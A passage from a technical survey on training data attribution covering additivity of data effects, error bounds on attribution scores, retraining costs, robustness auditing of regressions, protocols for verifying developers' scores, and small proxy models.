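The normalised residual is V divided by the mean square of F, which is the variance plus the squared mean, rather than by the variance alone. The two ratios would be the same if each query's outputs had a mean of zero, but the paper's appendix doesn't mention centring the outputs, and its plots suggest they were not centred. Most of the 20 randomly sampled queries in the plots have a normalised noise stability above 0.7 at every ρ, including ρ = 0, where centred outputs would give a value close to zero.

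Dividing by the mean square makes confident queries look better explained than they are. The table shows this for a case where joint effects cause 40% of every query's variance and the margin always has a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Non-additive share of the variance | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.015 |

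If a query's mean margin is at least three standard deviations from zero, its normalised residual can't exceed 0.1, even if all of its variance is non-additive. The result for almost half of the queries therefore shows only that a constant plus a sum of scores has a squared error below a tenth of the mean square. The constant may account for most of that fit, so the result doesn't show that the sum explains 90% of the variance in their outputs. Dividing by the mean square could also be enough to produce the poorer fit near the decision boundary, since the table reproduces that pattern with the same non-additive share in every row.

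Dividing a query's normalised residual by 1 − h(0)/h(1) gives the corrected value, its non-additive share. For a normalised residual of 0.05, that share is 17% if h(0)/h(1) is 0.7, and 50% if it is 0.9.

Sampling error is a separate problem. Estimates based on two sets of ρ had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 across queries, which the paper takes as a sign of remaining noise. Some of that agreement may come from the mean margins, which affect both sets of estimates in the same way.

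### A centred version with limits on both sides

Centring the outputs also gives a simpler test that needs only one value of ρ. Let r be the correlation between F(S) and F(S′). If F is additive, r equals ρ, and joint effects pull it below ρ, because they contribute ρ², ρ³ and so on. Working out the two extreme cases gives

1 − r/ρ ≤ V / variance of F ≤ (1 − r/ρ) / (1 − ρ).

Dividing the covariance between outputs on S and S′ by the covariance between outputs from two runs on the same subset removes seed noise from r.

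Suppose the auditor in the running example uses pairs with ρ = 0.5, which for random halves means that S and S′ share about three quarters of their examples, and finds r = 0.4. The non-additive share is then between 0.2 and 0.4. The mean squared residual was 0.64, so wrong scores account for 0.24 to 0.44 of this 0.64, and a better attribution method could remove that part.

These limits apply to the true r, which takes many runs to estimate. With 400 pairs and two runs per subset, the estimate of r in this example has a standard error of about 0.08. The lower limit of 0.2 then has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is not clearly above zero. Reducing the lower limit's standard error to 0.05 would take roughly 4,500 pairs, or 18,000 training runs, though the same models can be reused for every query. Smaller values of ρ bring the two limits closer together but make the estimates noisier.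 With 600 pairs at ρ = 0.2, the lower limit's standard error would be about 0.2 even without seed noise.

### Tasks where sums fail

Heidari and colleagues (October 2026) collected the strongest evidence against additivity. In their simplest case, there are four groups of training data, and a model succeeds only if it was trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. They score each group by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the outcome when the group is added to those already present, taken over every order of adding the groups. By symmetry, each group's value is 1/4.

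The scores of any two groups therefore add up to 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because the prediction never varies. The scores contain no error, and no other scores would explain any of the variance among pairs. If each group instead entered independently with probability one half, the best additive predictor would explain 57% of the variance, because subset size would then vary and larger subsets succeed more often.

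Trained models show a similar loss of predictive accuracy. In an eight-group reasoning task, a small transformer applies three relations in a row, each a shift by some number. Two interchangeable groups teach each relation. Heidari and colleagues fitted several datamodels to 128 retraining outcomes and tested them on unseen subsets of four groups. A kernel datamodel's direct predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes. When they instead summed Shapley values computed from the same datamodel, the correlation fell to 0.386. A linear datamodel got 0.341 either way, so the low figure isn't peculiar to Shapley values. All these figures come from one training seed.

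In the Qwen2-7B fine-tuning test, the linear datamodel had a held-out R-squared of 0.579 and the single tensor model had 0.668, but this gap is weaker evidence of non-additive effects than it looks. The test had only ten groups of four documents each and 88 distinct subsets, and the tensor model's R-squared had a standard deviation of 0.084 across splits of those subsets. A datamodel with all pairwise effects scored 0.565, no better than the linear one. The 42% of the variance that the linear datamodel left unexplained is an upper limit on the non-additive share, because it also includes fitting error and seed noise.

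Retraining on every possible subset avoids fitting error. Heidari and colleagues did this for a model learning arithmetic. They divided the training expressions into eight groups, trained on all 256 subsets with three seeds each, and measured accuracy every two epochs. For expressions with five operators, the non-additive share of the variance reached about 66% during training and was about 22% at the end. Some of this may be seed noise left after averaging over the three seeds, since eight weights can fit only about 3% of the noise across 256 subsets and the rest counts as non-additive.

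Two of the groups were random halves of the five-operator data, which plausibly explains the change over training. Around the time the model learned the skill, the two halves together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. By the end of training, either half made the other partly redundant. A single score for each half cannot describe both situations, and an LDS computed at the end would not reflect the earlier one.

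A simpler experiment shows that joint effects also occur outside neural networks. For a naive Bayes classifier of news articles with ten groups of training data, a linear datamodel fitted on half of the 1,024 subsets had a normalised squared error of 0.479 on the rest, compared with 0.014 for a tensor model. This classifier has no seed noise, and 512 subsets are plenty to estimate ten weights, so nearly all of the 0.479 must be non-additive variance.

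### Why linear datamodels often fit well

All of these tasks are small, and Heidari and colleagues designed the reasoning tasks to contain strong joint effects. They chose the shifts so that missing relations could not cancel each other out, and they replaced any relation absent from the training data with one that does nothing. Each group was also a large part of the optional data. In the news experiment, each class was split across only two or three groups, so a random subset could lose a whole class, whereas a random half of CIFAR-10 contains about half of every class.

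Splitting the data more finely can make a smooth effect almost additive. Suppose the output is the square of the fraction of relevant examples that the subset contains. At α = 0.5, the non-additive share of the variance is about 5% with eight relevant examples and 0.05% with 1,000. But if the effect has a sharp threshold, so that the model succeeds only when more than half of the relevant examples are present, the non-additive share approaches 36% as their number grows.

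The best-known evidence for additivity comes from Ilyas and colleagues' linear datamodels on CIFAR-10. On new random halves of the training set, the datamodels' predictions had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 models. But this correlation pools 10,000 queries, and some queries have much higher margins than others whatever the subset. If the queries' mean margins had a standard deviation of 5, and each query's margin had a standard deviation of only 1 across subsets, always predicting each query's mean would give a correlation of 0.98. The paper also shows a linear relationship within individual queries, but only for three random examples.

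Their comparison with the seed-noise floor suits the question better. A datamodel's squared error on single runs minus the floor equals its mean squared residual for F, which is an upper limit on V. This difference has to be very small to be convincing, because the floor is high. If λ is 3.43, an error 5% above the floor still leaves 17% of the variance of F unexplained.

The tests of exact derivatives also limit how large joint effects could be, though only for small removals from a single training run. With 5% of the data removed, the unexplained share was under 1% on TinyStories and 37% on CIFAR-10. Joint effects must therefore be very small on TinyStories, but the unexplained share on CIFAR-10 could come from joint effects or from curvature.

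The choice of output also affects how well a sum fits. Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin over the probability of the correct class, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest why this may help. They model the probability as an S-shaped function of the share of relevant examples present. The probability levels off near 1, where one more example changes almost nothing, but the log-odds are exactly a sum. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and ten examples each add 1. Training on a random half of the data then typically gives a probability of 99%, and an additive predictor explains all of the variance in the log-odds but only 48% of the variance in the probability. For a query near the decision boundary, with log-odds running from −5 to 5, it explains 96% of the variance in the probability, so the choice matters most for queries the model classifies confidently.

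Changing the output would not help much in the reasoning tasks. In a twelve-group version, the log probability of the right answer averaged about −0.001 for subsets that Heidari and colleagues had selected and that contained every required relation, and about −10 for random subsets. If an output takes only two values, any increasing transformation just shifts and rescales it, which leaves the non-additive share unchanged.

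## Bounding the influence missed for a chosen example or group

An auditor usually asks about a particular example or group. The mean squared residual on random subsets limits how much of that example's or group's influence the scores can have missed, but the limit is loose for a single example and soon becomes useless as the group grows.

The mean squared residual equals α(1 − α) times the sum of the squared errors in the scores, plus the non-additive variance V. None of these terms is negative, so no single squared error can account for more than the total. If w is an example's score and a is its average influence, then

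|w − a| ≤ √(mean squared residual / (α(1 − α))).

For a group of m examples, the auditor needs the error in the summed score. When the sum of squares is fixed, the sum of m errors is largest if they are all equal, which makes it √m times the limit for one example:

|Σ(w − a)| ≤ √(m × mean squared residual / (α(1 − α))).

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, the subsets are random halves, and the scores leave 75% of the variance of F unexplained. The first bound is √(0.75/0.25), or about 1.7 standard deviations of F. If that standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, one example with a score of zero could still lower the predicted probability from 73% to 32%. If the effects were additive and all 50,000 influences were the same size, each would be √(4/50,000), or 0.009 standard deviations, which is roughly 190 times smaller than the bound.

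The table gives the largest possible error in the summed score for random halves, in standard deviations of F.

| Unexplained share | One example | Ten examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.7 | 5.5 | 17 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 0.25% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

The scores must leave at most 0.25% of the variance unexplained to rule out a missed influence of a tenth of a standard deviation, and at most 0.2% to lower the bound to ten times the equal-share influence. The TinyStories results come closest, leaving 0.7% to 0.9% unexplained, but they are for one fixed seed and removals of 1% or 5% of the data.

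An estimate of V tightens the bound a little. In the earlier example with a mean squared residual of 0.64, joint effects accounted for at least 0.2 of it, so wrong scores account for at most 0.44, and the bound for one example falls from 1.6 to 1.3. Allowing for sampling error loosens the bound, because the 95% upper limit on the mean squared residual was 0.81, which raises the bound to 1.8.

When all subsets are the same size, as in the LDS protocol, the auditor learns the errors only up to a common constant, so the bounds apply to each error minus the average error. This constant rarely matters for one example, but it adds up over a group. If every score is too low by 0.0001 standard deviations, the summed score of 5,000 documents is too low by 0.5, and no test on equal-sized subsets can reveal it. The auditor can detect such an error by training on subsets of two sizes. If the mean output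 rises by 0.5 between subsets of 22,500 and 27,500 examples, the influences average about 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001, which the auditor can compare with the average score.

### Checking a named example with existing models

The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst example. A given mean squared residual could come from one large error and perfect scores for the other 49,999 examples. Once the auditor chooses an example, they can get a much better answer from the models already trained for the LDS, because about half of those models were trained on that example and half were not.

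The auditor subtracts the average residual over the subsets that lack the example from the average over the subsets that contain it. The difference estimates a − w, the influence that the score missed. Park and colleagues use the same comparison on raw outputs as a baseline, which they call empirical influence. Using residuals instead removes the variation that the scores already explain.

Suppose the auditor has 400 random halves with two runs each, and the seed noise of one run has the same variance as F. If 75% of the variance is unexplained, the two-run residuals have a variance of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, in units of F's variance. The difference then has a standard error of √(4 × 1.25/400), or 0.11, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.22 standard deviations of F either way. This margin is about an eighth of the general bound of 1.7, and computing it requires no further training.

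The same data can test all 50,000 examples at once, but the intervals are wider. Dividing the 5% error rate by 50,000 widens them to about 0.55 either way, if the normal approximation holds that far into the tails. An auditor who finds no difference above 0.5 can then bound every example's missed average influence at about 1.05.

For a group, the auditor can regress the residuals on the number of group members in each subset. The slope estimates the average error per member. For ten examples, the 95% interval for the summed error extends about 0.7 either way, compared with a general bound of 5.5. But this tests only a sum of average influences, which can be very different from the effect of deleting the whole group.

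### When a group matters more than its members

The earlier example with two clashing training examples, A and B, shows the problem. The model answers correctly only when it is trained on exactly one of them, which happens for half of the random subsets. Each has an average influence of zero, but if both are deleted, the model never answers correctly.

Saunshi and colleagues give the exact gap for any group I. Take a random subset S and remove whichever members of I it contains. The average drop in F is

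α × Σ aᵢ − Σ (−1)^|J| × (α/(1 − α))^(|J|/2) × c_J.

The first sum runs over the members of I and has a factor of α because each member was in S only a fraction α of the time. The second sum runs over every subgroup J of two or more members, where |J| is the size of J and c_J is the coefficient of its joint effect in the expansion of F. For A and B at α = 0.5, the first sum is zero and the only joint coefficient is −0.5, so the formula gives a drop of 0.5.

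They also prove that, for a group of m examples, the second sum is smaller in size than

(1 − α)^(−m/2) × √V.

At α = 0.5 the factor multiplying √V is 2 for a pair and 32 for ten examples.

Removing the group from a random subset leaves a training set like a random subset that happened to contain none of the group. For ten examples and random halves, only one subset in 1,024 contains none of them. If F differed from the prediction by J on all of those subsets and matched it on the rest, the mean squared residual would be only J²/1,024, so J could be 32 times the root-mean-square residual. This holds whether the error comes from wrong scores, joint effects, or both. If the scores leave 75% of the variance unexplained, the average effect of deleting ten examples could differ from the prediction by up to 28 standard deviations of F.

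Larger sampling fractions make this worse. At α = 0.9, the factor for ten examples is 100,000, because almost no subset leaves out all ten. In the earlier example, with log-odds clipped to a range of 9.2 units and a standard deviation of 1, the bound for a group of seven exceeds the range even at α = 0.5.

An auditor who knows the group before training can avoid the exponential factor by keeping the group together, so that each subset contains all of it or none of it. Half of the subsets then lack the group, and the difference in mean residuals between the two halves measures the group's effect, including joint effects. With 400 subsets and two runs each, the interval again extends about 0.22 in either direction, whether the group has ten members or 1,000.

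### The threshold example and observed deletions

Saunshi and colleagues also construct a case in which the exponential growth happens. A model answers a query correctly if its training set contains more than half of the relevant examples. Suppose there are 21 relevant examples, so the model needs at least 11, and the auditor asks about deleting ten of them.

| Sampling fraction | Predicted drop, α × sum of average influences | True average drop |
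|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00006 | 0.69 |

At α = 0.9 the model nearly always has more relevant examples than it needs, so adding one more almost never matters. Deleting ten removes the surplus, and the model usually fails. The drop is about 11,000 times the sum of the ten average influences. Saunshi and colleagues' formula, (2(1 − α))^(1 − m) / m, implies that this ratio should be at least 195,000. The discrepancy arises because their derivation uses approximations suited to groups that are a small part of the relevant set. At α = 0.5 the formula does not guarantee that the drop exceeds the sum, and in the table the drop is smaller.

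The effects of observed deletions look much less extreme. Saunshi and colleagues point out that when Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, the effect grew at most in proportion to the number removed. Koh and colleagues' influence functions also ranked group removals well, though their estimates of the effect sizes were wrong. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that measuring a margin instead of a probability may be part of the reason, because group effects on the log-odds add up exactly in a smooth version of the threshold example.

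This is good evidence that the exponential bound is far too pessimistic for typical groups in image classification. It is weaker evidence about the groups that would worry an auditor, because Ilyas and colleagues did not search for groups with low scores and a large joint effect. Such groups can exist in trained networks, since predictions for chosen removals failed badly on the reasoning tasks of Heidari and colleagues.

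### From random halves to the full training set

The bounds so far concern average influence in random halves of the training set, but an auditor usually asks about a model trained on all of it. In the threshold example, removing any ten of the 21 relevant examples from the full training set has no effect, but removing any 11 makes the model fail. Average influences at α = 0.5 predict a large effect in both cases, and those at α = 0.9 predict almost none in either.

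Park and colleagues tested whether scores computed at one subset size remain predictive at another, using CIFAR-2, the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10. They computed TRAK scores from models trained on half of the data, then measured the LDS on subsets containing a fraction α = 0.5 or α = 0.75 of the training set. The two LDS values were highly correlated across queries, and the scores remained predictive at α = 0.75, though the correlation was somewhat lower. They add that TRAK's success in removal tests on full training sets suggests the scores are still useful near α = 1.

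Part of the loss probably comes from seed noise. Additive effects produce a quarter less variance in F at α = 0.75 than at α = 0.5, and Park and colleagues trained only one model per subset in this test. If CIFAR-2 had the same noise-to-signal ratio as the median CIFAR-10 query, the lower variance alone would reduce the LDS by about a tenth. The comparison therefore supports using the scores to rank data at higher sampling fractions, but it doesn't bound the error for a named group because it compares rank correlations.

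Tests on random halves cannot set such a limit without a further assumption, because the values of F on the halves do not constrain its value on the full training set. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, which is that an arbitrary F could behave very differently at α = 0.5 and α = 0.6. They expect that a trained network would not change much with 20% more data, but they leave the mathematics of that stability to future work. An auditor can check for stability by measuring the group's effect as a block at α = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the estimates keep changing, extrapolating to the full data would be unsafe.

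### Retraining with and without the group

The most reliable way to find the effect of removing a named group from the full training set is to remove it and retrain. The auditor trains K models on all of the data and K models on the data without the group, each with its own seed, and compares the mean outputs. If s is the standard deviation of the seed noise, the difference has a standard error of s√(2/K). For a 95% confidence interval that extends h either way, the number of seeds per arm is

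K = 2 × (1.96 × s/h)², or about 7.7 × (s/h)².

Suppose the scores of 200 documents predict that removing them all lowers the log-odds by 0.3. The auditor finds mean log-odds of 2.1 with the documents and 1.2 without them, a drop of 0.9. If h is 0.5, the true drop is between 0.4 and 1.4, so the scores missed between 0.1 and 1.1 log-odds units. This missed effect includes errors in the scores, joint effects and the change from random halves to the full data. The width of the interval does not depend on the size of the group.

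The table gives the number of seeds needed per arm, with h measured in standard deviations of F across random halves. It assumes that training on the full data is as noisy as training on halves was for Vary and colleagues' median queries.

| Setting | h = 0.5 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (λ = 0.19) | 6 | 37 | 146 |
| WikiText-2 (λ = 0.39) | 12 | 75 | 300 |
| Noise equal to the variance of F (λ = 1) | 31 | 193 | 769 |
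| CIFAR-10 (λ = 3.43) | 106 | 659 | 2,636 |

For the entries below 15, the auditor should add about two seeds because the noise is estimated from so few runs. Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired outputs have a correlation of 0.5, half as many seeds are enough.

One set of full-data models can serve as the comparison for every group. An auditor who tests 20 groups and wants all the intervals to be valid simultaneously needs about 2.4 times as many seeds per arm as for a single group. The auditor should also name the groups before looking at these runs, since picking the group with the largest apparent effect would bias the result.

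The method suits large effects better than small ones. If the estimate agrees with a document's score, 31 seeds per arm at λ = 1 can show that the document shifted the output by no more than about half a standard deviation beyond that score. Measuring an influence of 0.009 with a margin of error of 0.009 would take about 96,000 seeds per arm.

### Worst-case removals in simple models

Direct retraining doesn't help an auditor who suspects no particular group and wants to know the largest effect that removing any k examples could have. Checking every group is impractical even for small data sets. With 400 observations, there are about a billion ways to remove four, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

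The spread of F across random halves poorly predicts the worst case, even when effects are additive and the scores are perfect. If 50,000 influences follow a normal distribution around zero, removing the 500 most positive lowers the output by about 12 standard deviations of F. Statisticians have studied worst-case removals mainly in linear regression, where retraining takes little compute and has an exact formula.

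Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, approximate the worst case with influence functions. They calculate how each observation's weight affects the result, pick the k observations whose removal should change it most in the chosen direction, and add up the predicted changes. Rerunning the analysis once without those observations gives the actual change, which is a lower bound on the worst case. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, they found a single observation, out of about 16,500, whose removal reverses the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

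This method can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust, because the approximation may miss a more damaging group. Some published studies overlooked this. For example, a study of incarceration in the American South used the method to report that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change its conclusion. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found a group of less than 6% of the data whose removal was enough to change it.

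Freund and Hopkins also tried to prove that no smaller group exists. For regressions with one yes-or-no treatment variable, such as those from seven microcredit trials, a fast greedy method finds the exact minimum. For other regressions with two or three variables, a general-purpose optimisation program often finds matching upper and lower limits on that minimum. On many real data sets with more variables, none of their methods gave a useful guarantee.

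Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, largely overcame that obstacle. Their method splits the effect of a removal into the sum of the removed observations' influence scores and a correction for how the removal changes the curvature of the remaining data. The sum is easy to maximise exactly by sorting. Their algorithm proves an upper limit on the correction for any k observations, without computing it for every group. Adding that limit to the sorted sum gives a certificate that holds for any data set, however the data arose.

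Rubinstein and Hopkins applied their method to a regression that tests whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, with 3,895 observations and 209 variables. Earlier methods had found 110 observations, or 2.8% of the data, whose removal reverses the conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins certified, in a 25-second calculation, that removing 0.7% or less cannot reverse it, so the true minimum lies between these two limits. For one regression on cash transfers, the two limits were equal, and the minimum is exactly five observations out of 4,543. For seven regressions on health insurance in Oregon, the limits differed by a factor of three to four.

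Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, find the exact worst group when the target is a single coefficient, after a first step has removed the effect of the other variables. Let xᵢ be the adjusted explanatory variable for observation i and rᵢ its residual in the regression. Removing a group lowers the coefficient by

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed observations) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining ones).

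The numerator is additive, but the denominator shrinks with each removal, which magnifies the effect. Observations that have little effect individually can therefore have a large effect when removed together. The algorithm handles this by guessing a value η for the largest possible effect.

1. Give each observation the value xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ².
2. Select the k observations with the highest values.
3. Compute the actual effect of removing them and use it as the new η.
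4. Repeat until the selection stops changing.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always ends at the worst group. The result is exact only if the first adjustment step stays fixed, because the procedure does not repeat that step after each removal. It took less than 200 milliseconds to select 100,000 observations out of a million. In a trial in Mongolia, a greedy search that removed one observation at a time made an early choice it could not undo and fell further and further behind the true worst case.

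Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that least-squares regression very probably withstands the removal of any k observations when k is a tiny fraction of the data, provided that the observations are independent, extreme values are rare and the variables are not nearly redundant. In studies that had turned out to be fragile, they found that the data violated these conditions. Many of the influential observations in the cash-transfer data had outcomes five or ten standard deviations above the mean, and those in the growth data came from only a few countries and years. The theorem applies to typical data that meet the conditions, so it can't guarantee that a particular data set is robust.

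*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives how large the maximal influence in a linear regression would be by chance, so an analyst can test whether an observed group is unusually influential.

For neural networks, *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives a certificate based on interval arithmetic. At each training step, the algorithm computes a range that contains the gradient no matter which k examples are added or removed. It carries these ranges through training to produce a guaranteed range for every parameter of the final model, given a fixed initialisation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to data poisoning and unlearning. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for errors that cancel, so the ranges tend to widen during training, and a valid certificate may be too wide to be useful.

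| Method | Where it applies | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Broderick and colleagues | Many smooth statistical models | An approximation; one rerun can prove fragility |
| Freund and Hopkins | Regressions with few variables | A certificate where the upper and lower limits meet |
| Rubinstein and Hopkins | Regressions with up to about 1,000 variables | A certificate for any data set, sometimes loose |
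| Konrad and Kuschnig | One coefficient, with the adjustment step fixed | The exact worst case |
| Azar and colleagues | Regression on well-behaved random data | A theorem about typical data, not a certificate |
| *Abstract Gradient Training* | Neural networks with a fixed initialisation | A certificate, possibly very wide |

The regression certificates can cover part of a larger system. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that their method can also certify a single prediction, by bounding how far it can move when any k training examples are removed. An auditor could use this when a developer fits a linear regression to the outputs of a frozen neural network. Konrad and Kuschnig study a simple case, a regression that uses a pretrained network's measure of the similarity between two sentences to predict how similar people find them. For one pair with a predicted score of 0.81, pushing the prediction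 above 1 requires removing 2,545 of the 5,749 training pairs. That figure covers only the data used to fit the regression, not the much larger data set used to train the network.

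## Bounds when few or no retrainings are affordable

A data contributor who is paid according to attribution scores can rarely train hundreds of models to check them, and the developer who computed them may profit if they are wrong. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel study this situation in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, where an outsider with a small computing budget must decide whether to accept scores from a developer with a large one.

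The obvious way to check the developer's predictions is to train models on fresh random subsets and compute the mean squared residual. If the output has a limited range, estimating the residual's true value to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² training runs, regardless of training set size.

### Why the squared error is not enough

This check bounds the residual, but it does not show whether better scores were available. Karchmer and colleagues give the example of scores with a squared error of 0.22 when other scores would have achieved 0.022. A developer who pays contributors in proportion to their scores could compute the best scores, halve them all and save half the money. The squared error would rise, but an outsider would have no grounds to object without knowing how low it could have been.

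To fix this, they test the difference between the squared error of the developer's scores and that of the best additive predictor. Both errors include the non-additive variance V, so subtracting one from the other cancels V and leaves only the error due to wrong scores. The table shows three cases in which F has a variance of 1.

| Scores | Squared error | Lowest possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
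| Best scores, nearly additive query | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The same scores, halved | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Best scores, strong joint effects | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

An outsider who accepts any squared error below 0.5 would accept the halved scores and reject the honest ones in the last row. An outsider who tests the gap would reject the halved scores and accept the honest ones, even though the honest ones still leave 80% of the variance unexplained. In the earlier example of two clashing training examples, scores of zero for everything are optimal, so they would pass the gap test perfectly while explaining nothing. The gap is evidence about the developer's work, but the outsider still needs the squared error to bound the influence the scores miss.

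The gap can also be small when the scores unduly favour some examples. Suppose effects are additive and 50,000 examples have influences of equal size. Doubling the scores of 500 examples adds only 1% of the variance of F to the squared error, so a check with ε = 0.05 could miss a doubling for 2,500 examples.

The calibration slope can detect uniform halving with less compute. Regressing the outputs on the best additive predictions gives a slope of 1, and halving the scores raises it to 2. For the halved scores in the table, 100 single training runs would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.2 if seed noise had the same variance as F. A slope of 2 doesn't prove bad faith, since influence functions can also underestimate effects, but it shows that payments based on the scores are too small.

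### Two verification protocols

To estimate the gap, the outsider needs to know the lowest squared error that any scores could achieve, but doesn't need to find those scores. The noise-stability estimator of Saunshi and colleagues estimates this error using on the order of 1/ε³ training runs. In the simpler protocol, the developer sends the scores and the outsider does all the checking.

The second protocol moves most of that work to the developer and needs only two messages.

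1. The outsider draws the roughly 1/ε³ subsets that the noise-stability estimator needs, gives each a random seed and sends the list to the developer.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with the attribution scores.
3. The outsider retrains a secret random selection of about 1/ε² of these models and rejects the scores if any result differs.
4. The outsider uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible squared error.
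5. The outsider trains about 1/ε² more models, on subsets the developer has not seen, to estimate the squared error of the scores, and rejects them if the gap is too large.

Because outputs are bounded, a dishonest developer has to falsify many models to change the estimate much, which makes detection likely. For example, if 30 of 3,000 returned models are false and the outsider retrains a random 300, the chance of missing all 30 is about 4%.

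Karchmer and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness means that if the developer follows the protocol and submits the best scores, the outsider accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen error rate. Soundness means that the outsider accepts scores whose gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ, regardless of the developer's strategy or computing power. General cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly would not achieve this, because a developer can run the computation correctly on badly chosen subsets.

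An honest developer can still fail, for example if influence functions explain 25% of the variance when the best additive predictor would explain 80%, a gap of 55 percentage points. The outsider should reject those scores as inaccurate but not conclude that the developer cheated.

The paper gives proofs but no experiments, and the orders of growth omit large constants, like those that pushed the earlier Hoeffding bound to 129,000 subsets. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of queries, because the queries share the same models. Going from one query to 2,000 at δ = 0.05 multiplies the logarithmic factor in the number of runs by about 3.5.

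Both squared errors must also come from predictors that include a constant term. The paper's squared-error formula omits the constant, and without it an honest developer could fail whenever the average output is far from zero.

The theorem treats the output as a fixed function of the subset, which Karchmer and colleagues justify by assuming a fixed training seed. The guarantee therefore covers models trained with that seed, not F(S). This limit matters because Lee and colleagues found that scores can be barely correlated between seeds.

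The algorithm uses a different seed for each run, so seed noise adds the same amount, on average, to both squared errors and cancels in the gap between them. The noise still makes the gap harder to estimate.

Even with the same seed, parallel hardware can produce slightly different models. The outsider may then have to accept outputs that agree within some tolerance, so a dishonest developer could shift every output by that much. The outsider also needs the training data and code, so the protocol doesn't help a contributor if the developer keeps them secret.

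### What a developer should publish

A developer who has already run an LDS test could let others compute a bound by publishing:

- the list of examples in each subset
- the predicted output for each subset and query, before any rescaling
- the output of every run in its original units, with at least two seeds per subset
- results for each query, not just their average
- a dated cryptographic hash of the scores, made before the subsets were drawn

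The data for 400 random halves of a 50,000-example training set, with two runs per subset and 2,000 queries, would take up about 12 megabytes. They would be enough to compute the calibration slope, remove seed noise from the squared residual and count how often large residuals occur. Adding pairs of overlapping subsets would let others estimate V too.

Repeated seeds also make results from different laboratories comparable. Vary and colleagues reconstructed five-seed scores from two seeds, and in seven of nine cases the bias was smaller than the random variation between reconstructions.

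Researchers already reuse published retraining results. The LDS benchmarks in the *dattri* library (2024) use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) took its 50 retrained models from that library. Fifty subsets give 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of random subsets have a residual above the largest observed.

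The outsider must also decide whether to trust the published outputs. If the outsider repeats 20 randomly chosen runs and all match, then with 95% confidence at most 14% of the published outputs are false. The outsider could instead train on 20 new subsets and conclude, without trusting the developer, that at most 14% of random subsets have a residual above the largest seen. In the worst case, therefore, spot-checking protects the outsider no better than ignoring the published outputs. Spot-checking is more useful when being caught in a single falsification would seriously harm the developer.

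### Small models as stand-ins

Even their developers cannot retrain the largest language models hundreds of times, so researchers study data influence in smaller proxy models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten training sets, including books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and compared the models' losses on six test sets.

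A proxy with 57 million parameters used 175 times less training compute than the 760-million-parameter reference model, yet its losses tracked the reference model's closely. The squared correlation across training sets was between 0.97 and 0.99 on four test sets, 0.89 on the Pile (a large text collection) and 0.65 on SQuAD (a reading-comprehension test). Some proxies were informative about the reference model even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. The smallest proxies, which used 370 times less compute, tracked the reference model poorly on SQuAD and on TriviaQA (a trivia test).

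This is good evidence that small models can show which of several very different data sources is better for a large one. But there were only ten training sets, so under a normal model the 95% interval for the SQuAD figure runs from about 0.13 to 0.91. The training sets also differed far more than two random halves of one corpus do. Suppose the proxy's predictions of the large model's loss are typically off by 0.05. If the predicted losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across data sources, the squared correlation is 0.99. With the same error but a standard deviation of 0.02 across random halves, the squared correlation would be 0.14.

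Khaddaj and colleagues also tested attribution directly, using TRAK scores from small image classifiers to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with the large model's own scores and no lower than 0.19 with the proxies' scores, even when the proxies were 1,000 times smaller. The drop was small, but even the large model's own scores explain only about 5% of the variance before any correction for seed noise, compared with about 4% for the worst proxy. The researchers acknowledge that more accurate attribution methods might depend on model size differently.

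Data selection was more sensitive to proxy size. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to fall once the proxy used a quarter of that model's compute.

A proxy's architecture can matter more than its size. The table shows how well TRAK scores from various proxies predicted the outputs of a ResNet-9 image classifier in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

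| Proxy | Parameters relative to the target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Small ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |

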